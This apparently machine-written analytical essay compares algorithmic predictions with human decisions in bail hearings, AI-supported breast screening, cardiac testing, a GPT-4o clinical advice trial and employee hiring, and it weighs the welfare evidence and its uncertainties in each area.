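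Luck doesn't explain all the differences. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges predicted from their earlier cases to be one point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.7 points worse in their later ones. The 43 judges classified as less skilled had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the algorithm's, or 350 extra people per 10,000 releases. The other 19 had rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, or 150 fewer people. The second group's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose its members using the same results.

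The less skilled judges also reacted strongly to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, or 56 more people jailed per 1,000 hearings. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change.

Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, since judges might have been accepting more missed court dates to prevent worse crimes, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This suggests that a trade-off between missed court dates and ordinary crimes doesn't explain most judges' worse results. The test is weaker for the rarest and worst crimes. The researchers used the lowest available cost in each category, which meant counting every crime against a person as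 an assault, so a judge who was unusually good at preventing murders would get almost no credit for it.

In the study, 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. An estimated 80% did worse than random selection in non-felony cases, compared with 14% in felony cases. Even in felony cases, 78% did worse than the algorithm.

The researchers also conclude that if the city released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%. This would require jailed defendants to be much safer than released ones, since the two rates imply that only about 9% of those jailed would have missed court or been rearrested. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate is one standard error higher, the 9% becomes about 15%, and if it is two higher, about 21%. The evidence that judges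 rank defendants' risk badly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rank it backwards, treating safer defendants as riskier.

### A trial in which the judge did better

Dane County is the only one of the three places with a randomised trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled in the trial of the Public Safety Assessment, and they present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

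Without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in just over 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but had no significant effect on errors. In most disagreements, the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge would have released the defendant on a signature, so following the algorithm automatically would have led to more needless bail. The estimates of missed crimes were too uncertain to show whether the extra bail would have prevented any.

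The unaided judge clearly did better only when r was at least 1.78. But Ben-Michael and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the algorithm.

An r of 1.78 implies that a court should require bail only from defendants whose risk of a new crime exceeds 64%. New criminal activity followed in 25% of cases across the trial, so a court that accepted this ratio would require bail from very few people. The evidence in favor of the judge is therefore clearest when neither the judge nor the algorithm should require bail often.

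Some people would accept that ratio. The median respondent in Stevenson and Mayson's survey considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary. By that measure, a needless bail order that led to two days in jail would be about twice as bad as a burglary, which meets the condition if burglary is the crime at stake. If jail time is instead valued at the low prices that defendants' own payments imply, the harm would be far too small to meet it.

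Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the trial data to search for the best rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. The rule they found withheld it in most cases, showing it only when the defendant had high risk scores and a warning flag for violence. Compared with never showing it, this rule would lower the error rate by one percentage point, which is 100 fewer errors per 10,000 hearings. Because they chose the rule and estimated its gain using the same small dataset, the true gain could easily be smaller.

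These errors are bail orders, not jail stays, so counting jail days for Dane County would require records of who was held and for how long.

### Why the results differ

Using a more complex algorithm seems to help, but not enough to explain why New York's outperformed judges and the Public Safety Assessment didn't. New York's algorithm used machine learning and about fifty variables, whereas the Assessment uses age and nine facts about criminal history. But the mid-Atlantic city also used a simple points system, and it still outperformed most judges. When Angelova and colleagues built a more sophisticated algorithm like New York's for the same city, it lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, or 40 people per 10,000 releases, which is a sixth of the gap between the judges and the simple score. In New York, machine learning's gains were 25% larger than those of logistic regression,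 a standard statistical method. The mid-Atlantic city developed its score on its own defendants, and a good local fit may matter more than sophistication.

The cutoff is a more promising explanation. The New York and mid-Atlantic studies set the algorithm's release rate equal to the judges'. In Dane County, a policy table converted the risk scores into a recommendation, taking into account factors such as the county's resources. The trial therefore tested the score and the table together. If officials choose a harsh table, it will recommend too much bail even when the scores are highly accurate.

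The table below uses the mid-Atlantic estimates to compare the judges there with two cutoffs for the same score. The city's own cutoff would release 84.5% of defendants, which is close to the judges' rate, and a stricter one would release 69.4%.

| Per 10,000 defendants | Jailed | Released and committed misconduct | Jailed needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,720 | 1,320 | 1,570 |
| Score, at the city's cutoff | 1,550 | 1,170 | 1,250 |
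| Score, at a stricter cutoff | 3,060 | 800 | 2,390 |

At the city's cutoff, the score makes fewer errors of both kinds than the judges, so it is better for any r. At the stricter cutoff, it jails 820 more people needlessly than the judges do and prevents 520 more cases of misconduct, so the judges do better if r is above 0.63. The score and the defendants are the same at both cutoffs, but a researcher who saw only the stricter recommendations might report that algorithms are harsher than judges and often worse, which is close to what happened in Dane County.

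The table also affects how judges behave. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and Albright attributes this to the recommendation itself rather than the prediction behind it. One reason may be that a recommendation gives the judge some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

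An algorithm can also give judges cover to detain people. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election become much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct rates. So following an algorithm more often doesn't guarantee the gains in the New York simulation. Those gains came from detaining high-risk defendants in place of low-risk ones, and a judge who follows only the recommendations to detain adds people to the jail without releasing the low-risk defendants already being held.

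The judges may also have differed. If a tenth of judges in one city can beat an algorithm, a trial elsewhere could easily include one who does. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe one judge deciding with and without the recommendation, so their result may reflect that judge more than judges in general. In New York, the algorithm did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, although that comparison relied on imputed outcomes.

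Working conditions could also contribute to the gap. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge in those conditions has little chance to learn anything that isn't already in the algorithm's data, so rushed hearings may account for part of the 2.4 points. Giving judges more time might close some of the gap while leaving the decisions to them.

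Finally, the studies treat missing outcomes differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues report bounds, which leave many comparisons undecided. Angelova and colleagues extrapolate from lenient judges, which gives precise answers if the extrapolation is right. When they tried simple bounds on their own data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge, the share was at least 87%. The studies therefore differ in how conclusive they are partly because the researchers made different assumptions, not only because the courts differ.

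The available evidence can separate some of these explanations. Tests within a single city suggest that a more complex algorithm adds a modest amount. When methods are compared on the same data, the mid-Atlantic result requires more than simple bounds, while New York's holds even under a severe assumption about jailed defendants. But Dane County differs from the other places in its tool, table, judge and defendants all at once, so comparing the three places can't show which difference was decisive.

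Researchers can use the trial's own data to test other rules, including one that recommends bail only at higher scores. If they chose a cutoff that required bail exactly as often as the judge did, the harshness of the table would no longer affect the result. If the score still led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did, the reason would probably be that the judge was better at telling dangerous defendants from safe ones.

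## How many missed cancers and heart attacks does the gap amount to?

Breast screening programmes can eventually identify many of the cancers they missed, whereas courts cannot observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks normal but she is diagnosed with breast cancer before her next screening, her case is called an interval cancer. Researchers can count interval cancers to estimate false negatives without doing a biopsy on every woman.

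### What AI support changed in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with an AI-supported procedure among about 106,000 Swedish women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7% of mammograms with the highest score, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The readers could see the score and, after a first look, turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas.

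Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers. Scaled up to a million women, the results are:

| Per million women screened | Double reading | With AI support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 4,955 | 6,372 | +1,417 |
| Interval cancers | 1,760 | 1,550 | −210 |
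| Women recalled for more tests | 19,424 | 20,926 | +1,502 |
| False positives | 14,469 | 14,554 | +85 |
| Readings by a radiologist | 2.07 million | 1.15 million | −0.92 million |

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Almost all the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, so very few of them were false alarms.

The figure of 210 fewer interval cancers is much less certain than the saving in radiologists' work. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate under double reading without AI, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. For a million women, this means between about 620 fewer interval cancers and 320 more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an interval for the difference between the rates, equivalent to between 700 fewer and 280 more per million. The two ranges differ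 because the first treats the rate under double reading as exactly known. In the trial, the rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a difference of 11.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers with AI support. AI support cut the number of readings by 44%, and the trial narrowly met its aim, with an upper limit of 18% for the increase in interval cancers. The best estimate is a reduction, but the trial did not establish one. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* called MASAI the first demonstration that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients, but the interval cancer results are not strong enough to support that claim.

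### Why 29% more cancers found is not 29% fewer missed

Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers, 29% more than the 262 that double reading found. Interval cancers, which surface before the next screening, fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. They would have fallen by about 76, to 17, if all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have surfaced in that time.

Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Yet by the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the 65 extra cancers may be tumours that double reading would find at a later round, and others may never have caused trouble. Some of the difference may also be luck, because with counts this small the true excess could be from about 10 to 120.

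Better reading also can't prevent most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Swiss radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women who had developed interval cancers and judged that 31% of the cancers had potentially been missed. The other 69% showed nothing abnormal even in hindsight, and many of those tumours had probably grown since the screening. If the same share applied in Sweden, perfect human reading would have prevented about 29 of the 93 interval cancers under double reading, so preventing 11 would be a substantial achievement. The 31% is uncertain, though, because it depends on how much the reviewers know about each case.

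Newer software may not help much with interval cancers, the ones that radiologists miss at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

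Sensitivity can also rise without any fall in interval cancers, because researchers calculate it here by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 76 additional cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%, a rise of 4.6 percentage points. Most of the reported 6.7-point rise could therefore have come from finding cancers that weren't going to surface in the next two years.

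### Earlier diagnosis or overdiagnosis

Finding those cancers one screening round earlier can mean a smaller operation and a better chance of survival for women whose tumours would have become dangerous. Finding a tumour that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis, and the woman undergoes surgery or radiotherapy she didn't need.

Of the 76 additional cancers MASAI found with AI support, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI support found 12 more high-grade ductal carcinomas in situ but no more low-grade ones, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. It also found more of the invasive subtypes that tend to have a worse prognosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets this pattern as a sign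 of real clinical benefit.

That reading is reasonable but uncertain. Hernström and colleagues sorted the invasive cancers by grade and found the largest increase in grade I, the least aggressive-looking (100 with AI support against 67 with double reading). Both methods found about the same number of tumours over 20 mm, so the extra tumours found with AI support were small, and small tumours are the hardest to classify as urgent or harmless.

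The German results are more concerning. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the PRAIM study of 461,818 women in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. AI support was associated with about 1,000 more cancers found per million women, but about 600 of these were ductal carcinoma in situ. The increase in invasive cancers was about 400 per million, with a 95% interval from 200 fewer to 1,000 more. The researchers acknowledge that some of the in situ cancers may be overdiagnosed and that only further follow-up can show how many.

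Later screening rounds can help separate the two explanations. If AI leads to earlier diagnoses, the women it screened should have fewer cancers, especially large ones, at their next screening, and the totals in the two groups should converge. Overdiagnosed cancers would instead keep the AI group's total permanently higher. The comparison works best if both groups are screened the same way in the later round.

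### From interval cancers to years of life

To value MASAI's result in years of life, an analyst needs to know how much each avoided interval cancer extends a woman's life. Comparing women's survival after screen-detected and interval cancers would overstate this benefit. Earlier diagnosis lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even if it doesn't delay death. Fast-growing tumours are also more likely to appear between screenings, so interval cancers would be deadlier even with equally good care.

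Invented figures can show how the calculation works. Suppose that finding a cancer at screening rather than as an interval cancer lowers a woman's risk of dying from it by 10 percentage points, and that a woman who dies from it loses 15 years of life.

| Per million women | Change in interval cancers | Change in deaths | Years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 210 fewer | 21 fewer | 315 gained |
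| Favourable end of the range | 620 fewer | 62 fewer | 930 gained |
| Unfavourable end of the range | 320 more | 32 more | 480 lost |

Miller and colleagues valued a year of healthy life at $179,000 when they estimated the costs of crime. At that value, the best estimate comes to about $56 million, or $56 for each woman screened.

The table leaves out about 1,200 additional cancers per million that screening found but whose detection didn't reduce interval cancers. Suppose bringing a diagnosis forward by one round gains 0.3 healthy years on average and an overdiagnosis loses 0.3. If all 1,200 are earlier diagnoses, the total gain rises from 315 years to 675. If all 1,200 are overdiagnoses, the gain becomes a loss of 45 years. These cancers could therefore matter more than the interval cancers that the trial was designed to count.

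### When nobody reads the mammogram

Radiologists read mammograms in both of MASAI's groups and made every decision about whom to recall. The trial compares radiologists' decisions with and without AI support, so the 210 interval cancers are an estimate of the value of that support, including the AI's advice on which mammograms need a second reader. They don't measure the welfare cost of keeping a radiologist in charge.

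MASAI offers a hint of what would happen without a radiologist. The software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and the protocol told radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39%. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision. Automatic recall would have brought in about 400 more women. Whether the radiologists were right not to recall them depends on how many later developed cancer.

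A Stockholm trial called ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing AI by itself. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, two radiologists found 250 cancers among 55,581 women, and one radiologist plus AI found 261. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many as the two radiologists (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04). That is about 90 fewer cancers per million women (range about 310 fewer to 180 more). The AI read the mammograms alone, but according to Hernström and colleagues, any it scored as suspicious went to a meeting of two radiologists, so people still decided whom to recall.

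A Spanish trial went further by letting software make the decision for most women. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software classified low-risk examinations as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts:

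| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by a radiologist | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found by this strategy only | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with 64% less work, but it caused about 190 more false alarms, and recalls rose too much to meet the trial's standard for non-inferiority. If all 30 cancers were worth finding, the AI strategy is better when r, the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a missed cancer, is below about 0.16. That seems likely, since most false alarms end after more imaging. The threshold would be lower if some of the 30 cancers were overdiagnosed, and the AI strategy found 35% more cancers in situ but only 10% more invasive ones.

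Using AI doesn't necessarily lead to more recalls. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's programme, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% with AI-assisted reading, while detection rose. Other changes to the programme may have contributed. Programmes can also set their software to be more or less cautious.

Even Córdoba's 30 additional cancers don't measure the harm of requiring a person to read every examination, because radiologists could use AI under that rule too. The harm depends on what people would add by reading the examinations that the software classifies as low-risk. In Córdoba, radiologists reading without AI found 11 cancers in those examinations, nine of them in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

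PRAIM provides much larger numbers for the same question. Its software labelled 57% of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them all, some with a viewer that displayed the label and others without it.

| Cancers that radiologists found in examinations the AI called normal | Number found | Per million women screened |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba, ordinary mammography | 2 | 115 |
| Córdoba, tomosynthesis | 9 | 644 |
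| Germany, at least one reader could see the label | 20 | 77 |
| Germany, neither reader could see the label | 25 | 124 |

Estimates for ordinary mammography are fairly close, at roughly 80 to 120 cancers per million women, although the Spanish figure is based on two cases. German radiologists found fewer cancers in these examinations when they could see the reassuring label. They may have looked less carefully. If so, radiologists required to read every examination would find fewer cancers than their unaided skill suggests.

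Reading the examinations labelled normal also did some harm. In the German AI group, it led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer. If false alarms were the only harm, leaving these examinations unread would be better for any r above about 0.011. Only 82 of the recalled women needed a biopsy, so most false alarms meant an anxious wait and another appointment. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on each normal-labelled examination, which adds up to about 170 hours of double reading for each cancer found. A programme short of radiologists might prevent more harm by spending those hours on difficult cases.

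Eisemann and colleagues simulated a programme in which nobody read these examinations. It found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading and recalled 15.0% fewer women. This result is modelled from an observational study, and the choice of model affects it. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer and often opened it for mammograms already labelled normal, which left more of the suspicious ones in the comparison group. Before adjustment for this, AI support was associated with 0.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women and a higher recall rate. After adjustment, it was associated with 1.0 more per 1,000 and a slightly lower recall rate.

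Neither study can show how many interval cancers would result from leaving examinations unread. In Córdoba, doctors acted on the findings of both strategies, so the radiologists could still find at once a cancer that the AI strategy missed. The table includes only cancers that people found. Tumours that both the radiologists and the software missed don't affect the comparison, since reading those examinations wouldn't have helped the women. England began a trial of AI-aided screening at 30 sites in November 2026, but The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives no results.

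### Whom doctors test for a heart attack

The missing-outcome problem is harder in emergency care, because doctors test only some of the patients who might have a blocked heart artery. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied these decisions using records from a large hospital and national Medicare claims. The tests were stress tests and cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries. They trained an algorithm on tested patients to predict which tests would lead to treatment, such as a stent to open a blocked artery.

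Over-testing is the easier error to find because tested patients have results. Doctors tested many people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and those tests seldom led to treatment. On average, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, which many health economists would accept. For the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it cost more than $1 million. An average can therefore make testing look worthwhile even when much of it isn't.

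The researchers used two kinds of evidence for under-testing. First, they followed high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested and found that many soon had serious heart problems or died. This shows that the patients were at risk, but not that testing would have helped. For example, a doctor may have known that a patient was too frail for surgery. The researchers excluded patients who were very old or had a poor prognosis, but records can't capture everything a doctor sees.

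Their stronger evidence comes from differences between shifts. Patients don't choose which emergency team is on duty, so the researchers could compare teams that test more with teams that test less, much as other researchers compare strict and lenient judges. More testing had little effect on the average patient's health, but it improved outcomes for patients with high predicted risk.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are high-risk, and that 30 of them die under a team that tests little and 25 under a team that tests more. If 95 of the other 9,500 die under either team, overall deaths fall only from 1.25% to 1.20%. A study of deaths across all patients could easily miss the one-sixth reduction among high-risk patients.

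Because doctors both over-test and under-test, moving tests from low-risk to high-risk patients could reduce both errors, as in a matched-rate comparison. Paying doctors less per test would be a cruder remedy because it could also discourage useful tests. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that financial incentives can't easily explain why doctors make both errors. Doctors seem to use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

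These results come closer to a welfare estimate than a comparison of accuracy would, because the differences between shifts measure how testing affects patients. But they are based on past decisions, not on a trial in which doctors or software used the predictions. Ludwig and colleagues later drew on them to argue that better-targeted testing would save Medicare money.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, later tested a related kind of warning in a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients. In one group, doctors received an alert if an algorithm predicted a high risk of death from the electrical trace of a patient's heart. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The trial measured deaths directly, so we don't have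 to assume how many lives a better prediction saves. But it covered deaths from any cause, not missed heart attacks, and it again compared doctors with and without advice.

### Advice from a language model

Language models can advise on a whole consultation instead of predicting a single outcome, which makes their effect on patients harder to measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most primary care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The tool checked their notes as they entered them and suggested diagnoses and treatments. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it.

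Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations. When clinicians had the tool, the odds that the experts rated a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for a treatment plan were 71% higher. In Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy for medical imaging, these are improvements in the doctor's thinking and the treatment plan. The next level is the patient's health, which the trial measured by counting treatment failures within 14 days.

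| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,654 | 4,693 |
| Treatment failures | 94 (2.0%) | 102 (2.2%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 17 | 14 |

The raw counts suggest about 15 more treatment failures per 10,000 patients with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated 50 fewer, with a range from 130 fewer to 10 more. The adjustment makes sense because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it. But the estimate changes sign after adjustment, and the adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is a weak basis for a welfare calculation.

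Better plans may not have improved health partly because most patients recover from common illnesses whichever plan they get. Clinicians also often departed from the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious warning, and rated 92% of its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought that 72% of the clinicians' choices about whether to follow it were unjustified. Following the advice more closely might have helped more patients, but following all of it would have included the 4% that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate.

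The trial found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, including whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, leaving the clinics a small saving before the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice, but finding out whether it saves lives would still take a much larger trial. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

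## How much pay and output does the gap amount to?

Few employers could run a trial large enough to show whether better hiring raises their output, so personnel psychologists have long relied on a formula to convert a gap in predictive accuracy into money. It is the oldest method of doing this. Hubert Brogden devised it in 1949, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser later developed it.

### The utility formula

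The formula compares two ways of choosing the same number of people from the same applicants, such as an interviewer's judgment and a test:

gain = N × T × (v₁ − v₀) × S × z̄ − K.

- N is the number of people hired, and T is the average number of years they stay.
- v₁ and v₀ are the validities of the new and old methods. Validity is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, so a useless method has a validity of 0 and a perfect one has a validity of 1.
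- S is the standard deviation of job performance in dollars a year. It is roughly how much more a worker who outperforms 84% of colleagues is worth than an average one.
- z̄ is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. It rises as the employer becomes choosier.
- K is the extra cost of the new method.

If performance rises in a straight line with the score, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average performs, on average, v standard deviations above average, which is worth v × S dollars a year. Perdomo's formula for tutoring places calculates the value of prediction in the same way, except that it spreads the gain over the whole population instead of over the people chosen.

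Suppose a company hires 100 of 500 applicants at a salary of $50,000, and each hire stays for two years. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top fifth of applicants average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With S at $20,000, each 0.01 of validity is worth 100 × 2 × 0.01 × $20,000 × 1.4, or $56,000. Switching from interviews (validity 0.38) to an ability test (validity 0.51) is therefore worth $728,000. Testing all 500 applicants at $100 each costs $50,000, which leaves $678,000.

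### What a good worker is worth

The $20,000 is the least certain number in that calculation. It comes from a rule of thumb, popularised by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, that S is at least 40% of salary. Researchers had asked supervisors to estimate the dollar value of the output of an average worker and of one who outperforms 85% of colleagues, and the difference was often 40% to 70% of salary.

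Supervisors rarely have to put a price on a colleague's output, so these answers are educated guesses. They also tend to measure output, not profit. A salesperson who sells $30,000 more of a product that cost $20,000 to make adds at most $10,000 in profit. At 20% of salary, the gain in the example would be $364,000 before testing costs, and at 70% it would be $1.27 million.

The rule also fits some jobs poorly. If everyone on an assembly line has to work at the line's pace, there may be little variation in output for a test to predict, however high the salary.

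### Validities that were too high

The 0.51 and 0.38 come from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter that personnel researchers have cited thousands of times. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most such figures were considerably too high.

This is a version of the selective labels problem. Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so researchers measure validity, the correlation between scores and job performance, only among people who were hired. If the employer hired only high scorers, their scores cover a narrow range, and the correlation is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists therefore adjust it upwards.

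In a later article on what the revision means for employers, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain why this adjustment was too large. It was based mostly on studies that tested applicants and then followed those hired, whose scores can span a very narrow range. But about 80% of the studies it was applied to had tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen on other grounds. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so the adjustment inflated the result.

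The revision cut the validity of ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century puts it at 0.23, perhaps because more jobs now depend on teamwork. Unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer improvises, fell from 0.38 to 0.19. Structured interviews, which ask every applicant planned questions, fell only from 0.51 to 0.42. In the example company, the revisions have these effects:

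| Gain from replacing unstructured interviews, before costs | 1998 validities | 2022 validities | With the newer figure for ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test instead | $728,000 | $672,000 | $224,000 |
| Structured interview instead | $728,000 | $1,288,000 | $1,288,000 |

The gain from structured interviews rose by more than three quarters even though all the validities fell. This happened because the formula uses the difference in validity between two methods, and the validity of unstructured interviews fell about twice as far as that of structured ones. Structured interviews have the highest average validity on the revised list, above ability tests. An employer whose staff judge applicants poorly may therefore gain more by organising their judgment better than by replacing it with a test score.

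Validity varies widely around these averages from one workplace to another. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66. If the example company switched from an average unstructured interview to a structured one, it would lose $56,000 at the low end of that range and gain $2.6 million at the high end.

Oh, Le and Roth criticize the revised figures, arguing that the range of scores can be narrow among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but only where the employer originally hired on a basis that closely resembled the test and took a tenth of applicants or fewer. They consider it implausible that the typical study meets these conditions. They make no adjustment where they lack good evidence of how large it should be, so some of their estimates may be too low.

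Most employers use several methods together, which changes the value of each one. Dropping the ability test from a set of six methods lowers their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old validities, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. Switching to the new validities cuts the test's contribution at the example company from $1.12 million to $280,000. With either set, an analyst who values a prediction tool as though the employer had no other information will overstate the gain.

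### Managers who overrule the test

Field studies can check whether better selection achieves what a formula predicts. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked.

The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, which allowed a comparison of workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

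This result measures the value of giving managers a score. To study overrides, the researchers counted how often each of 445 managers hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, as a share of the opportunities to do so. The average was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, after adjusting for location and the mix of applicants. Workers would stay about 15% longer under managers with override rates near the bottom of the range than under those near the top.

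Hoffman and colleagues also tracked some applicants whom managers first passed over but the same firm hired in a later month. Those rated green or yellow stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise.

Managers who overrode the test more often did not hire faster workers, so speed does not seem to explain why they chose people who left sooner. Among about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, their hires completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, against an average of 8.4, a difference that could easily be chance.

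An example with invented costs shows what the difference in tenure might be worth. Suppose workers stay 100 days on average and each new one spends three weeks in training at $600 a week. Keeping one position filled for a year then takes 3.65 hires and $6,570 of training. That cost falls by about $860 if workers stay 15% longer and by about $1,300 if they stay 25% longer. These savings are useful for a large call centre, but much smaller than those the utility formula gives for better-paid jobs.

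The evidence on overrides is observational. The researchers saw whom managers hired but not who turned down an offer, so a manager whose best applicants had gone elsewhere could look like one who ignored the test. They tried to limit this by averaging over many hiring rounds and comparing managers at the same location. They also warn that removing discretion could demoralise managers, and that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in complex jobs.

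### An algorithm that overrode recruiters

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment with a hiring algorithm for software engineers, whose job is more complex. A large company trained the algorithm on past applications to predict who would get a job offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer.

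The company randomly chose half of the 800 applicants to get an interview automatically, while recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the recruiters nor the interviewers knew about the experiment. About 50% of the applicants screened by recruiters got an interview. The automatic interviews added about another 30% of applicants, whom recruiters would have rejected. Most of the rest had withdrawn.

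Those extra candidates did well:

- They passed the interviews 37% of the time, and were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom the algorithm and the recruiters both chose.
- When the company offered them a job, 87% accepted, a higher rate than in the comparison group.
- Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

If these figures hold, giving 400 such applicants automatic interviews would add about 120 interviews and 39 hires. This estimate is tentative because the draft is missing several comparison figures and gives the advantage in acceptance as 18% in one place and about 15% in another.

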